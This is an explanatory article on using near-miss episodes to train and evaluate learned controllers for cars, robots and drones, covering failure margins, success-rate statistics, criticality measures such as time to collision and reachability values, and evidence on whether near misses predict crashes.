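# Near-miss data for training and evaluating learned controllers

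## Near misses, success rates and learned controllers

A near miss is an episode in which something almost went wrong, such as a car braking to a stop a hand's breadth from a cyclist or a delivery drone clearing a power line by half a metre. If a trained neural network was in control, its developers can treat the record of the episode as evidence about the network, build a test from it, or add it to the training data. The success rate, the usual measure of quality, leaves this information out because it counts a trip that narrowly avoided a collision the same as one on which the car never came within ten metres of anybody.

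The network in this example is a learned controller, or policy: a trained function that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. The input might be camera images and joint angles, and the output a steering angle or a short sequence of arm movements. The controller works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the world and therefore what the sensors detect next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, organise a survey of robotics around this loop. Their running example is a robot that has to wash a cup but closes its gripper without securing the cup. That outcome alone doesn't identify the cause. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may be out of date, the grasp may be poor, or the arm may have moved too late.

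Imitation learning trains a controller from demonstrations. Engineers record skilled people doing the task, pairing the sensor readings at each moment with the action the person took. Training then adjusts the network's parameters until its output for each observation is close to the person's action. The method needs good examples but no definition of success. However, good drivers seldom get into danger, so their recordings rarely show how to get out of it. If the controller drifts into a state that no demonstrator visited, the recordings don't show what to do there.

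Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward, a number that the designers assign to what happens. The controller tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour those that led to more reward over the whole episode. The algorithm estimates the direction of each adjustment by averaging over a batch of samples. If only one sample in a million is dangerous, almost every batch contains no information about danger. Liu and Feng quantify the resulting noise in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). They assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the direction on average, and that the size of a sample's contribution does not depend on whether the sample was dangerous. At that rate, the variance of an estimate from all the data is then at least a million times that of an estimate from the dangerous samples alone. The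 problem gets worse as the controller becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous events to learn from.

### Failure sets, margins and the near miss

An episode is one run of the controller from a starting state to an end, such as one trip or one simulated scenario. Judging whether it went well requires a failure set, which is the set of states that count as failure. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) specifies one for a car-racing simulator, where a car has failed if it is outside the track boundaries or in contact with another vehicle. The paper describes the set with a margin, a function g that gives a number for each state x and is below zero exactly when x is in the failure set. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that a common choice for g is the signed distance to the failure set, which is the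 distance to the set's edge, counted as positive when the machine is outside the set and negative when it is inside.

A test can count as a failure even if nothing touches. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026), a study of how a drone should dodge other aircraft, records a collision whenever a helicopter or light aircraft enters an imaginary cylinder around the drone, 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high. An aircraft that passes 5 metres away at the same height therefore counts as a collision. For hot-air balloons, the zone is a sphere with a radius of 17.5 metres.

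Let m be the smallest value that g takes during an episode, and let ε be a threshold that the evaluator picks. The episode is a failure if m is negative, a near miss if 0 ≤ m < ε, and a clear pass if m is at least ε. For example, suppose the failure set is "two vehicles touch", g is the gap between them in metres and ε is 0.5. If the smallest gap is 4 metres on one trip and 0.3 metres on another, and the vehicles collide on a third, the trips are a clear pass, a near miss and a failure, respectively. The success rate is two out of three because it counts the near miss as a success.

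The number of near misses depends on the threshold used to define them, and there is no standard one. *PRISM* (2026), which describes a safety system for automated vehicles, sets the threshold at 5 metres between the car and pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. In the driving dataset Argoverse 2, 73 of the 394 scenarios that include such road users (18.5%) fall within it. Few city pedestrians would call a car 4.9 metres away a near miss. A count of near misses is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and distance is only one of several possible margins.

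### What a success rate can establish

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, defines the success rate in the standard way, as the average score across episodes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its evaluations use 300 episodes per task on one simulated benchmark and 50 per task on another.

Suppose a controller completes 300 episodes without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n, or about 1% for 300 episodes.

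Medical statisticians know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley with the title "If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?" Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The approximation is rough for small n and very good after that:

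| Episodes, none failed | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The first row matters because robot experiments are expensive and ten trials are not unusual. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports two-sided 95% intervals for ten trials per method and task. With ten successes out of ten, the interval includes true success rates as low as 72%. All these figures also assume that the episodes are independent and that neither the controller nor its surroundings change. Three hundred replays of nearly the same scene therefore provide much less evidence than 300 independent episodes, and strictly speaking, the count should restart from zero when the network is retrained.

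For cars, the same arithmetic gives impractically long distances when the failure being counted is a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported crashes are much more common, at 190 per 100 million miles for human drivers, so by the rule of three about 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for crashes.

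The statistical case for near misses is that they are more common than crashes, so measuring their rate takes less driving. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for simulated motorway merging, where collisions are rare in short runs but low separations occur often enough to reveal a change in behaviour. However, a precise near-miss rate bears on crashes or deaths only if they rise and fall with near misses, and whether they do is a contested empirical question.

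An evaluator who records margins can distinguish controllers that have the same success rate. Two controllers that each complete 300 episodes out of 300 have the same 1% upper bound on their failure rate, even if one always keeps two metres from people and the other passes them at five centimetres. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops statistics for comparisons in which each robot trial yields more than a pass or a fail, and reports that these richer measures reduce the number of trials needed.

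### Neighbouring terms, and a second meaning

A near miss differs from a near-boundary state, which is a single state with a small margin, whatever happened afterwards. Every near miss contains at least one near-boundary state, but so does almost every crash, since a car that hits a wall was a metre away from it shortly before. A collection of near-boundary states therefore includes moments from both near misses and failures. A large margin doesn't guarantee that a state is safe, either. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres ahead, with no room to swerve, has a margin of 20 metres but will hit the wall, because stopping takes about 56 metres even with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. Control theorists use the term "unsafe set" for the states from which the machine will end in failure whatever it does.

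A counterexample is a state or episode that violates a stated requirement, so the label depends on the requirement. If a robot passes 0.8 metres from a person, the episode is a near miss under the rule "never touch anyone" and a counterexample to the rule "always leave 1.5 metres".

In machine learning, a "hard example" is a case that the model gets wrong, or gets right only with difficulty. Such a case can also be dangerous in the real world. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) uses clips of a robot coming within 1.5 metres of a person as "hard negatives", cases without a collision that a model could easily mistake for collisions. But dangerous situations aren't always hard for the model. A network that imitates a reckless driver may squeeze past a lorry with no prediction error, because the driver did the same.

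"Edge case" is the loosest of these terms. Engineers mostly use it for rare or odd circumstances, such as a horse on a motorway, whether or not they lead to a near miss. A controller may avoid the horse by thirty metres and then come much closer to a collision at an ordinary lane merge.

In traffic and aviation, a "near miss" is a success that almost failed, but in work on language models the phrase often means a failure that almost succeeded. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "Near-miss@k" as the share of a model's failed answers whose reasoning is correct except for the last k steps or fewer. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) counts a coding agent's failed run as a near miss if the code passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested behaviour, and 59% of 83 failed runs met that threshold.

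Confusing the two senses of "near miss" would harm training. Most of the behaviour in a failure that almost succeeded is worth keeping. A success that almost failed may contain behaviour that should be removed, but it may equally contain an excellent swerve in response to someone else's mistake. Robots can produce both kinds. For example, a gripper that closes just beside the cup has almost succeeded. The condition 0 ≤ m < ε covers only successes that almost failed.

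### Older traditions

People were learning from harmless events long before neural networks existed. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury in a workplace there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Later researchers have disputed the ratios, but people kept following his practical advice to study the no-injury accidents, because there are more of them and nobody has been hurt yet. Aviation adopted the idea after a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976 the United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting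 System, which takes confidential reports and is run by NASA so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator.

A single junction has too few crashes for road engineers to analyse statistically. In the late 1960s Perkins and Harris, at the General Motors research laboratories, put observers at intersections to count sudden braking and swerving. Their work led to the traffic conflict technique. A conflict was later defined as a situation in which two road users will collide if neither changes course or speed. Observers can often record a useful number of conflicts in days, whereas recording as many crashes would take years.

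### Recording, upweighting and shaping

People use pilots' reports and observers' tallies of near misses to redesign procedures and junctions. With a learned controller, developers can also use near misses for training, because the logs are already in a suitable form. They can record near misses, give them more weight in training, or let closeness to failure shape what the controller learns, but a reason for doing one of these is not necessarily a reason for doing the others.

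Recording near misses requires the least commitment from developers. They save the smallest margin from failure in each episode alongside the pass or fail result, without changing the controller. The open questions are how much this costs and which data to select, since a fleet of cars produces far more than anyone can keep or look at.

Upweighting makes some training examples count more, through larger weights in the loss or more frequent sampling. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that upweighting crashes alone is not enough. They say the training set should also contain episodes in which the car got out of trouble, so that the algorithm has rewards as well as penalties to learn from. In imitation learning, a controller that copies a narrow escape may also copy the driving that led to the danger.

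Reward shaping is the most far-reaching method because it changes the controller's goal. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) includes a reward with a "safety gate" that equals 1 if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from other objects throughout the evaluation period. If the car comes closer, the gate is at most 0.5, and it is lower the earlier this happens. A second term is reduced if the car first comes within 1 metre of another object less than 4 seconds into the run. The controller therefore loses reward for getting too close, even if it touches nothing. In dense traffic, it may learn to give people more room, or it may learn to keep waiting for a gap that never appears.

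## How closeness to failure is measured

Developers need a number for how close each episode came to failure, whether they record near misses, upweight them or build them into a reward. Many functions can serve as the margin g, and the choice affects which episodes count as close. Measured by distance alone, a car that creeps to a stop 30 centimetres from a garage wall comes closer to failure than one that passes 1 metre from a pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour, but hardly anyone would call the parking manoeuvre a near miss.

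*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) describes more than thirty measures of closeness to failure for traffic alone. Some apply to a single instant and others to a whole episode. An evaluator can turn a measure for an instant into one for an episode by combining its values over time, most simply by taking the worst value.

### Distance

Minimum clearance is the smallest physical distance between the machine and any obstacle during an episode. It must be measured from outline to outline, because two cars whose centres are 2 metres apart may already have collided. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into driving scenes, measures the distance from the region the car sweeps through to the edge of the hazard and compares it with a required clearance. Drives that meet the requirement get another score, which is highest when the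 clearance equals the requirement and falls as the car swings wider. More clearance isn't always better, since a car that swerves 5 metres around a traffic cone may end up in another car's lane.

Clearance is easy to measure and explain, and lawmakers use it. Several American jurisdictions require drivers to leave cyclists 5 feet (152 centimetres) when overtaking. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) describes measurements made with a single camera on a bicycle. A third of the passes were closer than 5 feet, and the closest was 88 centimetres. But clearance doesn't account for speed or direction, so it is the same for a car passing 88 centimetres away at 20 kilometres per hour as for a lorry passing at that distance at 80.

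### Time

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. The evaluator calculates it at each moment, and it is infinite if they would never touch. When one car follows another in a lane, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a TTC of 2 seconds.

Most of the problems with TTC come from its assumption that motion stays unchanged. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The gap isn't closing, so TTC is infinite. If the leader brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs 20 metres more to stop and hits the leader. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) applies this test, with the same braking rates and reaction time, to 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese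 expressway. It also assumes that a follower who is speeding up continues to do so until reacting. In 51.2% of the frames the follower was no faster than the leader, which makes TTC infinite, and 7.6% of those frames would have ended in a collision if the leader had braked. These collisions are hypothetical and depend on the assumed reaction time, but a list of low-TTC moments would leave out all of these frames.

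The opposite error is a false alarm, which occurs when someone is already responding to the danger. A car approaching a stationary queue at 10 metres per second, 15 metres away, has a TTC of 1.5 seconds even if it is braking at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared and will stop 2.5 metres short. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at junctions, mentions such false alarms and cites a finding that TTC performs worse for predictions more than about two seconds ahead.

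At junctions, TTC depends heavily on how the prediction represents the vehicles. Westhofen and colleagues explain that two points moving along crossing paths will almost never reach the crossing at exactly the same instant, so TTC is infinite in many scenes that deserve attention. Predicting the whole footprint of each vehicle solves this problem. It also changes TTC values in ordinary traffic. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) report in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that one-dimensional values can differ from higher-dimensional ones by about 20% even when TTC is below 1.5 seconds.

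O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, score a whole simulated drive by its lowest TTC. Other summaries rank episodes differently. "Time exposed" is the number of seconds for which TTC stays below a threshold, and "time integrated" also counts how far below it is. For example, the threshold might be 1.5 seconds, with TTC staying at 1.4 seconds for 2 seconds in one episode and dropping to 0.5 seconds for 0.2 seconds in another. The second episode is worse by lowest TTC, the first is ten times worse by time exposed, and the two tie at 0.2 by time integrated. Westhofen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet name a best way of combining values over time. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, acknowledge that relying on any single measure introduces a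 bias, and suggest evaluating several.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving an area, such as the part of a junction where two paths cross, and another entering it. If a van enters the area 0.8 seconds after a cyclist leaves it, PET is 0.8 seconds. Both times are observed, so measuring PET doesn't require predicting what either road user will do or knowing what they intended.

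PET can be calculated only after the event is over, so a controller can't use it to avoid that event. It also depends on both parties crossing. If the van's driver had braked hard, stopped just short of the patch and waited five seconds before moving on, PET would have been more than 5 seconds and the episode would have looked safe. PET is therefore best for finding encounters in which nobody reacted, and records of hard braking can be used to find the others.

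### Braking and the point of no return

A TTC of 2 seconds is more dangerous at a higher closing speed, because the car takes longer to lose that speed. Required deceleration, the constant braking that would just prevent a collision, accounts for this. If the obstacle or leading car keeps its speed, the required deceleration equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. For the 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, that is 100/40, or 2.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. A 60-metre gap closing at 30 metres per second also has a TTC of 2 seconds but requires 7.5 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a car on a dry road.

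Whether a required deceleration is dangerous depends on how much deceleration the brakes and the road can provide. The brake threat number is required deceleration divided by available deceleration, and at 1 or above, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The gentle case has a brake threat number of 0.31 on a road that allows 8 metres per second squared, and 1.25 on ice that allows only 2. Since the available deceleration is often uncertain, the crash potential index treats it as a random quantity and averages, over the episode, the probability that the required deceleration exceeds it. Like TTC, all three measures indicate no danger when the gap isn't closing and the leader isn't braking, even if the gap is short, because the required deceleration is then zero.

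The same arithmetic can also yield a distance. A car at speed v that can brake at a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so with a fixed obstacle d metres ahead, its spare distance is d − v²/(2a). Suppose that the obstacle is 20 metres away, there is no room to swerve, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared:

| | At 15 m/s | At 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance now | 20 m | 20 m |
| TTC | 1.3 s | 1.0 s |
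| Required deceleration | 5.6 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 14 m | 25 m |
| Spare distance | +6 m | −5 m |

A car 20 metres from an obstacle can stop with 6 metres to spare if it is travelling at 15 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the crash is already unavoidable. Full braking reduces the impact speed to about 9 metres per second, which may save lives but doesn't prevent the failure. The TTC values of 1.3 and 1.0 seconds barely reflect this difference.

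The car travelling at 15 metres per second covers the spare 6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so it can wait that long before it has to brake fully. Traffic researchers call this the time to brake. With a learned controller, camera processing, network computation and brake response all have to fit within this time.

### The reachability value

Braking in a straight line is only one way out of trouble. The reachability value covers all of them. For a state x, it is the largest value that the smallest future margin can still take, over everything the machine could do from x:

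V(x) = max over control signals of [min over future times of g].

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that some sequence of actions keeps the machine out of the failure set if and only if V(x) is zero or more. In their example, a small car on a race track can turn at no more than 60 degrees per second. Its tightest turn has a radius of 1.4 metres at its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and about half a metre at a third of that speed. The set of positions from which the car can stay on the track therefore shrinks as the car speeds up.

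If the car facing the obstacle can only brake, and g is the signed distance to the obstacle's surface, its reachability value is the spare distance, which is +6 metres at 15 metres per second and −5 metres at 20. The negative value is how far the car would travel past the surface if the obstacle didn't stop it. If there were a free lane to the left, the value at 20 metres per second might well be positive, although clearance, TTC and required deceleration would be unchanged.

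Other road users complicate this because the analyst has to assume how they will behave. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) uses the worst-case version, in which the machine acts to maximize the smallest margin while a disturbance, such as wind or another driver, acts to minimize it. A negative value then means that the machine can't guarantee its own safety, though it may still avoid failure if the other driver cooperates or happens to do nothing dangerous. The result depends heavily on how hostile the analyst allows the disturbance to be. If every oncoming car may swerve at the last moment, almost no state on a two-lane road is safe.

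V has two limitations for learned controllers. First, it is hard to compute exactly, because doing so requires equations for how the machine moves, and the standard numerical methods work only when a few numbers describe the state. For more complex states, engineers train a network to approximate V, which introduces errors. Second, V assumes the best possible driving. A positive V means that a crash can be avoided, but a badly trained controller can still crash from a state with a value of +6 metres because it doesn't brake. Engineers have to run the controller to find out whether it avoids the crash.

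Evaluators also have to decide how to summarise V. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an average value over 60 recorded encounters with cyclists and the share of states that were potentially unsafe. An average is a doubtful choice for finding near misses, because a long safe stretch can outweigh a brief dangerous moment. The lowest value in each episode identifies when the car came closest to being unable to avoid a collision.

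### Rules as formulas

A controller may have to meet requirements besides avoiding collisions, and it fails if, for example, a car runs a red light or a delivery robot doesn't arrive. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such requirements as formulas about measured quantities over time. Each formula has a robustness value that serves as the margin.

The calculation starts from simple comparisons. For "the distance exceeds 0.5 metres", robustness is the distance minus 0.5. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, because both conditions must hold, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, because a single violation makes it false, and "eventually" takes the maximum, because the condition only has to hold once.

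Suppose a delivery robot must always stay more than 0.5 metres from people and eventually get within 5 metres of the customer's door. On one trip it passes somebody at 0.8 metres and stops 1 metre from the door. The "always" part scores 0.3, the "eventually" part scores 4, and the whole formula scores 0.3. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that a positive score implies the robot met the requirement and a negative one implies it didn't. Because the score is 0.3, the verdict would be the same if every distance in the recording were wrong by less than 0.3 metres. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines the underlying idea as how far one can perturb a signal before the formula's truth value changes.

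The weakness of this score is that it compares quantities measured in different units. If the formula also contains a speed limit and the robot stays 0.2 kilometres per hour below it, the total score falls to 0.2, which ranks this as a closer call than passing somebody with 0.3 metres to spare. Expressing the speed in metres per second would change the score again. Engineers can rescale each part, for example by dividing it by the largest value they expect, but the choice of scale determines which part counts as the near miss. Reporting the parts separately avoids the problem.

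Closeness in time has to be measured separately from closeness in space, because a car may clear a level crossing with metres to spare but only half a second before the train arrives. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) distinguishes spatial robustness from time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing whether the specification is satisfied.

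Some uses need a score while the episode is still running. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) computes robustness on the part of a simulation completed so far. For an "always" rule, this running score can only fall, so it shows how close the car has come to breaking the rule. The score for an "eventually" rule can only rise, and it may start far below zero although nothing has gone wrong, as when a robot has just set off under the rule "eventually reach the door".

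### Hard cases

Clearance measures closeness in space, and time to collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure it in time. Required deceleration and the reachability value measure how much control remains. Closeness can also mean the probability that the episode would have ended in failure if small things had gone differently. No measure handles all of the following cases well.

When two cars drive side by side at the same speed, 0.3 metres apart, their small clearance shows that they are close to a collision. But TTC is infinite, required deceleration is zero, and PET doesn't exist because neither car crosses the other's path. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) points out that the usual TTC formula doesn't cover sideswipes, and proposes versions that do. Even a two-dimensional TTC stays infinite until one car starts to drift. At a drift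 of 0.1 metres per second, it is 3 seconds. If one driver swerves with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the gap closes in about 0.55 seconds, which leaves the other driver little chance to react. The danger comes from what a driver might do next, so only a worst-case or probabilistic measure captures it.

Racing drones and robot grippers have to work close to objects, so a small clearance doesn't necessarily mean they nearly failed. A gripper has to touch a cup to lift it, so its clearance is zero in every success. The failure set can instead be defined as, for instance, all states in which the grip force exceeds what the cup can bear, and the margin is then measured in newtons. A racing drone does have to avoid the edge of the gate, but passing it at 20 centimetres may be routine. Whether that clearance is safe depends on how precisely the drone holds its line, which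 the probability of hitting the edge takes into account. If the drone's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, 20 centimetres is ten standard deviations and practically safe. If the standard deviation is 15 centimetres, the drone will hit that edge on about 9% of passes.

An extra vehicle can block an escape route without changing the closest distance or the TTC. *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) therefore scores a scene by how many manoeuvres from a fixed list remain safe. In its illustration, the list is going straight, changing lanes left and changing lanes right, and two of the three are free of collisions. The count is crude and depends on the list, but it takes much less computation than a reachability value.

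Luck and skill are hard to tell apart in a near miss. Suppose one controller fails to detect a crossing van, keeps its speed and misses the van by 0.5 metres. Another detects a child stepping out 10.5 metres ahead while travelling at 10 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops 0.5 metres short. The two episodes have the same minimum clearance, but replaying them in simulation with small changes shows how they differ. If the van comes 0.2 seconds later, the vehicles collide because the controller never reacted. If the child steps out 0.2 seconds later, the car has only 8.5 metres left, but it can still stop by braking at 5.9 metres per second squared.

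If the worst-case reachability value fell below zero and no crash followed, the controller depended on someone else's behaviour to avoid one. A simpler check is the time to accident, which is the TTC when evasive action began. It is undefined for the van because nobody took evasive action.

To get a probability from replays, somebody must first decide which changes to make and how likely each one is. Laughter considers a single change, braking by the vehicle ahead. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) instead learns from traffic data what is normal in a given context and treats a conflict as an extreme case of ordinary interaction. A gap that is unusually small for a quiet street may therefore be normal in a traffic jam. This approach can miss behaviour that is dangerous but common. If everybody on a motorway follows too closely, a half-second gap does not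 count as extreme there.

### Choosing a threshold

Salah and colleagues explain that traffic researchers reserve "near miss" for conflicts severe enough to warrant review, usually because a measure has crossed a threshold. These thresholds vary widely, as they do for distance. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) finds TTC thresholds from 1 to 3 seconds in earlier studies, and uses 1.5 seconds for human drivers and 0.75 seconds for automated cars. Some researchers set the PET threshold as high as 6 seconds, which would include many routine crossings.

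Reaction time and braking capacity can help set the threshold for time to collision (TTC). A driver who takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a needs a gap of v·t + v²/(2a) to avoid a slower vehicle, where v is the closing speed. Dividing by v gives the required TTC, t + v/(2a). With a one-second reaction and braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 1.6 seconds at a closing speed of 10 metres per second and 2.9 seconds at 30. A fixed limit of 2 seconds would therefore flag some approaches at the lower speed when the driver could still brake in time, and miss some at the higher speed when it was already too late. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) also derives a required time from reaction time, closing speed and available braking, but it accounts for the uncertainty of the prediction and lets a trained model correct the result within limits.

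Changing the threshold doesn't fix a measure that doesn't suit the situation. In Laughter's expressway data, 14.4% of the frames classified as safe by time to collision (TTC) at a limit of 1.25 seconds would have led to a collision if the lead vehicle had braked. Raising the limit to 4 seconds reduced that share only to 13.6%.

The right threshold also depends on what the near miss is for. *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for correcting the behaviour of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The tool takes the log of a drive that broke a rule and picks out two moments. The violation moment is the first time step at which the rule's STL robustness falls to zero or below, and the near-miss moment is the first at which it falls to a threshold δ. If the speed limit is 60 kilometres per hour, δ is 5 and the car gains 1 kilometre per hour at each step from rest,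 the near-miss moment is step 55 and the violation moment is step 60. (Because the drive ends in a violation, the near-miss moment is strictly a near-boundary state.) GPT-4 receives a picture of each moment and writes a driving rule, such as keeping a longer distance when a vehicle is close ahead. The tool then applies the rule and repeats the drive in simulation.

Sun and colleagues tried seven values of δ on eight scenarios, allowing ten attempts at a repair in each:

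| δ | Scenarios repaired, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 20, 25 or 30 | 6 each |

A scenario in which the car turns right without yielding to vehicles going straight shows why both extremes of δ fail. With a small δ, the near-miss picture comes when the car is already in the other vehicle's way and can do little to help. With δ at 20, the picture comes before the turn begins and shows no sign of the problem. In another scenario, where the car drives too fast for bad weather, every value of δ worked because the picture of the violation was enough.

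The best value of δ, 15, is a distance in metres for the rule against collisions and a speed in kilometres per hour for a speed limit, so it sets quite different standards for different rules. Chance also affects the counts. In the scenario where the car gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle, only 15% of attempts succeeded even at the best setting, and at that rate ten attempts in a row would all fail about one time in five. Sun and colleagues also chose 15 using the same eight scenarios on which they report the tool's success, so other roads and rules may well need a different value.

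## Whether near misses predict failures

Once evaluators have chosen a measure and a threshold, they can count near misses. The count is evidence about crashes only if an argument like this one holds:

1. Near misses are far more frequent than failures.
2. Near misses and failures have the same causes.
3. So the frequency of near misses tells us how high the risk of failure is.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if about the same share of near misses turns into failures in each setting. Worn tyres may cause as many skids on a road across open fields as on a mountain road, but more of the mountain skids will end in a crash, so one can't infer the crash risk from the skids alone. Much of the evidence against the argument concerns this unstated assumption of a stable ratio.

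### How much more frequent near misses are

Some of the best figures for road traffic come from naturalistic driving studies, in which volunteers drive as usual for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The 100-Car study followed 241 drivers in the Washington area for about a year in 2004 and 2005. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compares 68 of the study's crashes with 760 near-crashes, about 11 per crash. It defines a near-crash as an event in which someone had to brake or steer close to the limits of their vehicle to avoid a collision.

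SHRP 2, a much larger American study, recorded about 3,100 drivers over 33 million miles. According to *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, a dozen search algorithms and a manual check found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trip files. That is fewer than two near-crashes per crash, although Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that most of the crashes were minor. The number of near-crashes found also depends on how people search the recordings and which events they keep. *Why Studying Near Crashes Matters*, a post from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes an analysis of 4,818 near-crashes from the same study.

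Reporting rules can make near misses appear less common than injuries. Yorio and Moore studied 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). The mines reported 99,643 injuries that led to lost or restricted working days but only 22,140 accidents without injury. The regulator requires mines to report only certain kinds of injury-free accidents, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, so most near misses never reach the database.

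A learned controller can log every trip, so nobody has to decide whether to report a near miss. But Salah and colleagues warn that many datasets are good enough to study ordinary encounters, but far fewer are good enough to label near misses credibly, which requires precise, unbroken tracks of the road users. An evaluator can get more near misses by loosening the threshold that defines them, though the extra episodes are less like crashes and less likely to have the same causes.

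### Whether the causes are the same

Heinrich stated the common-cause premise most strongly in the 1931 edition of his book, where he wrote that the 330 accidents in his ratio, 300 of them harmless, "all have the same cause". Manuele reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich dropped this sentence from the second edition and called the accidents "similar" instead. In the third edition, he added that they involved the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes, and nobody has found his original records.

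The fourth edition of Heinrich's book, published in 1959, was the first to give the size of the study, more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that over 4,500 of them would have to be accidents in which nobody was hurt, which firms rarely kept files on. Heinrich's "major injury" also covered any injury reported to an insurer or the state, so his ratio does not measure deaths.

Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Under Heinrich's ratio, he would have ten chances in eleven of escaping injury. No single ratio can apply to both this fall and a stumble on level ground.

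Manuele also uses American compensation claims to argue that preventing small accidents does not reduce severe ones equally. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of claims worth less than $2,000 fell most. The reduction was about a third as large for claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about a fifth as large for those above $50,000. These figures are evidence against equal reductions, but severe claims also fell, so a weaker link between small and severe accidents is still possible.

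Yorio and Moore looked for that link within individual mines. Mines that had a death in a given year had reported, on average, 1.21 accidents without injury per 200,000 working hours the year before, almost seven times the 0.18 reported by other mines. Their rate of injuries with lost or restricted days was only about twice as high, at 3.62 against 1.70. A likely reason is that the reportable accidents without injury, such as explosions, roof falls and hoist failures, involve forces that can easily kill. Manuele himself accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when a high-energy source is present. By the same reasoning, near misses at high speed are better evidence about road deaths than near misses at parking speed.

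Each additional accident without injury raised the odds of a death at the mine in the following year by only 8%, and by 2% after Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and other incidents. Large mines have more accidents of every kind, so raw counts partly measure size. Similarly, an evaluator who compares two fleets of cars has to adjust for distance driven.

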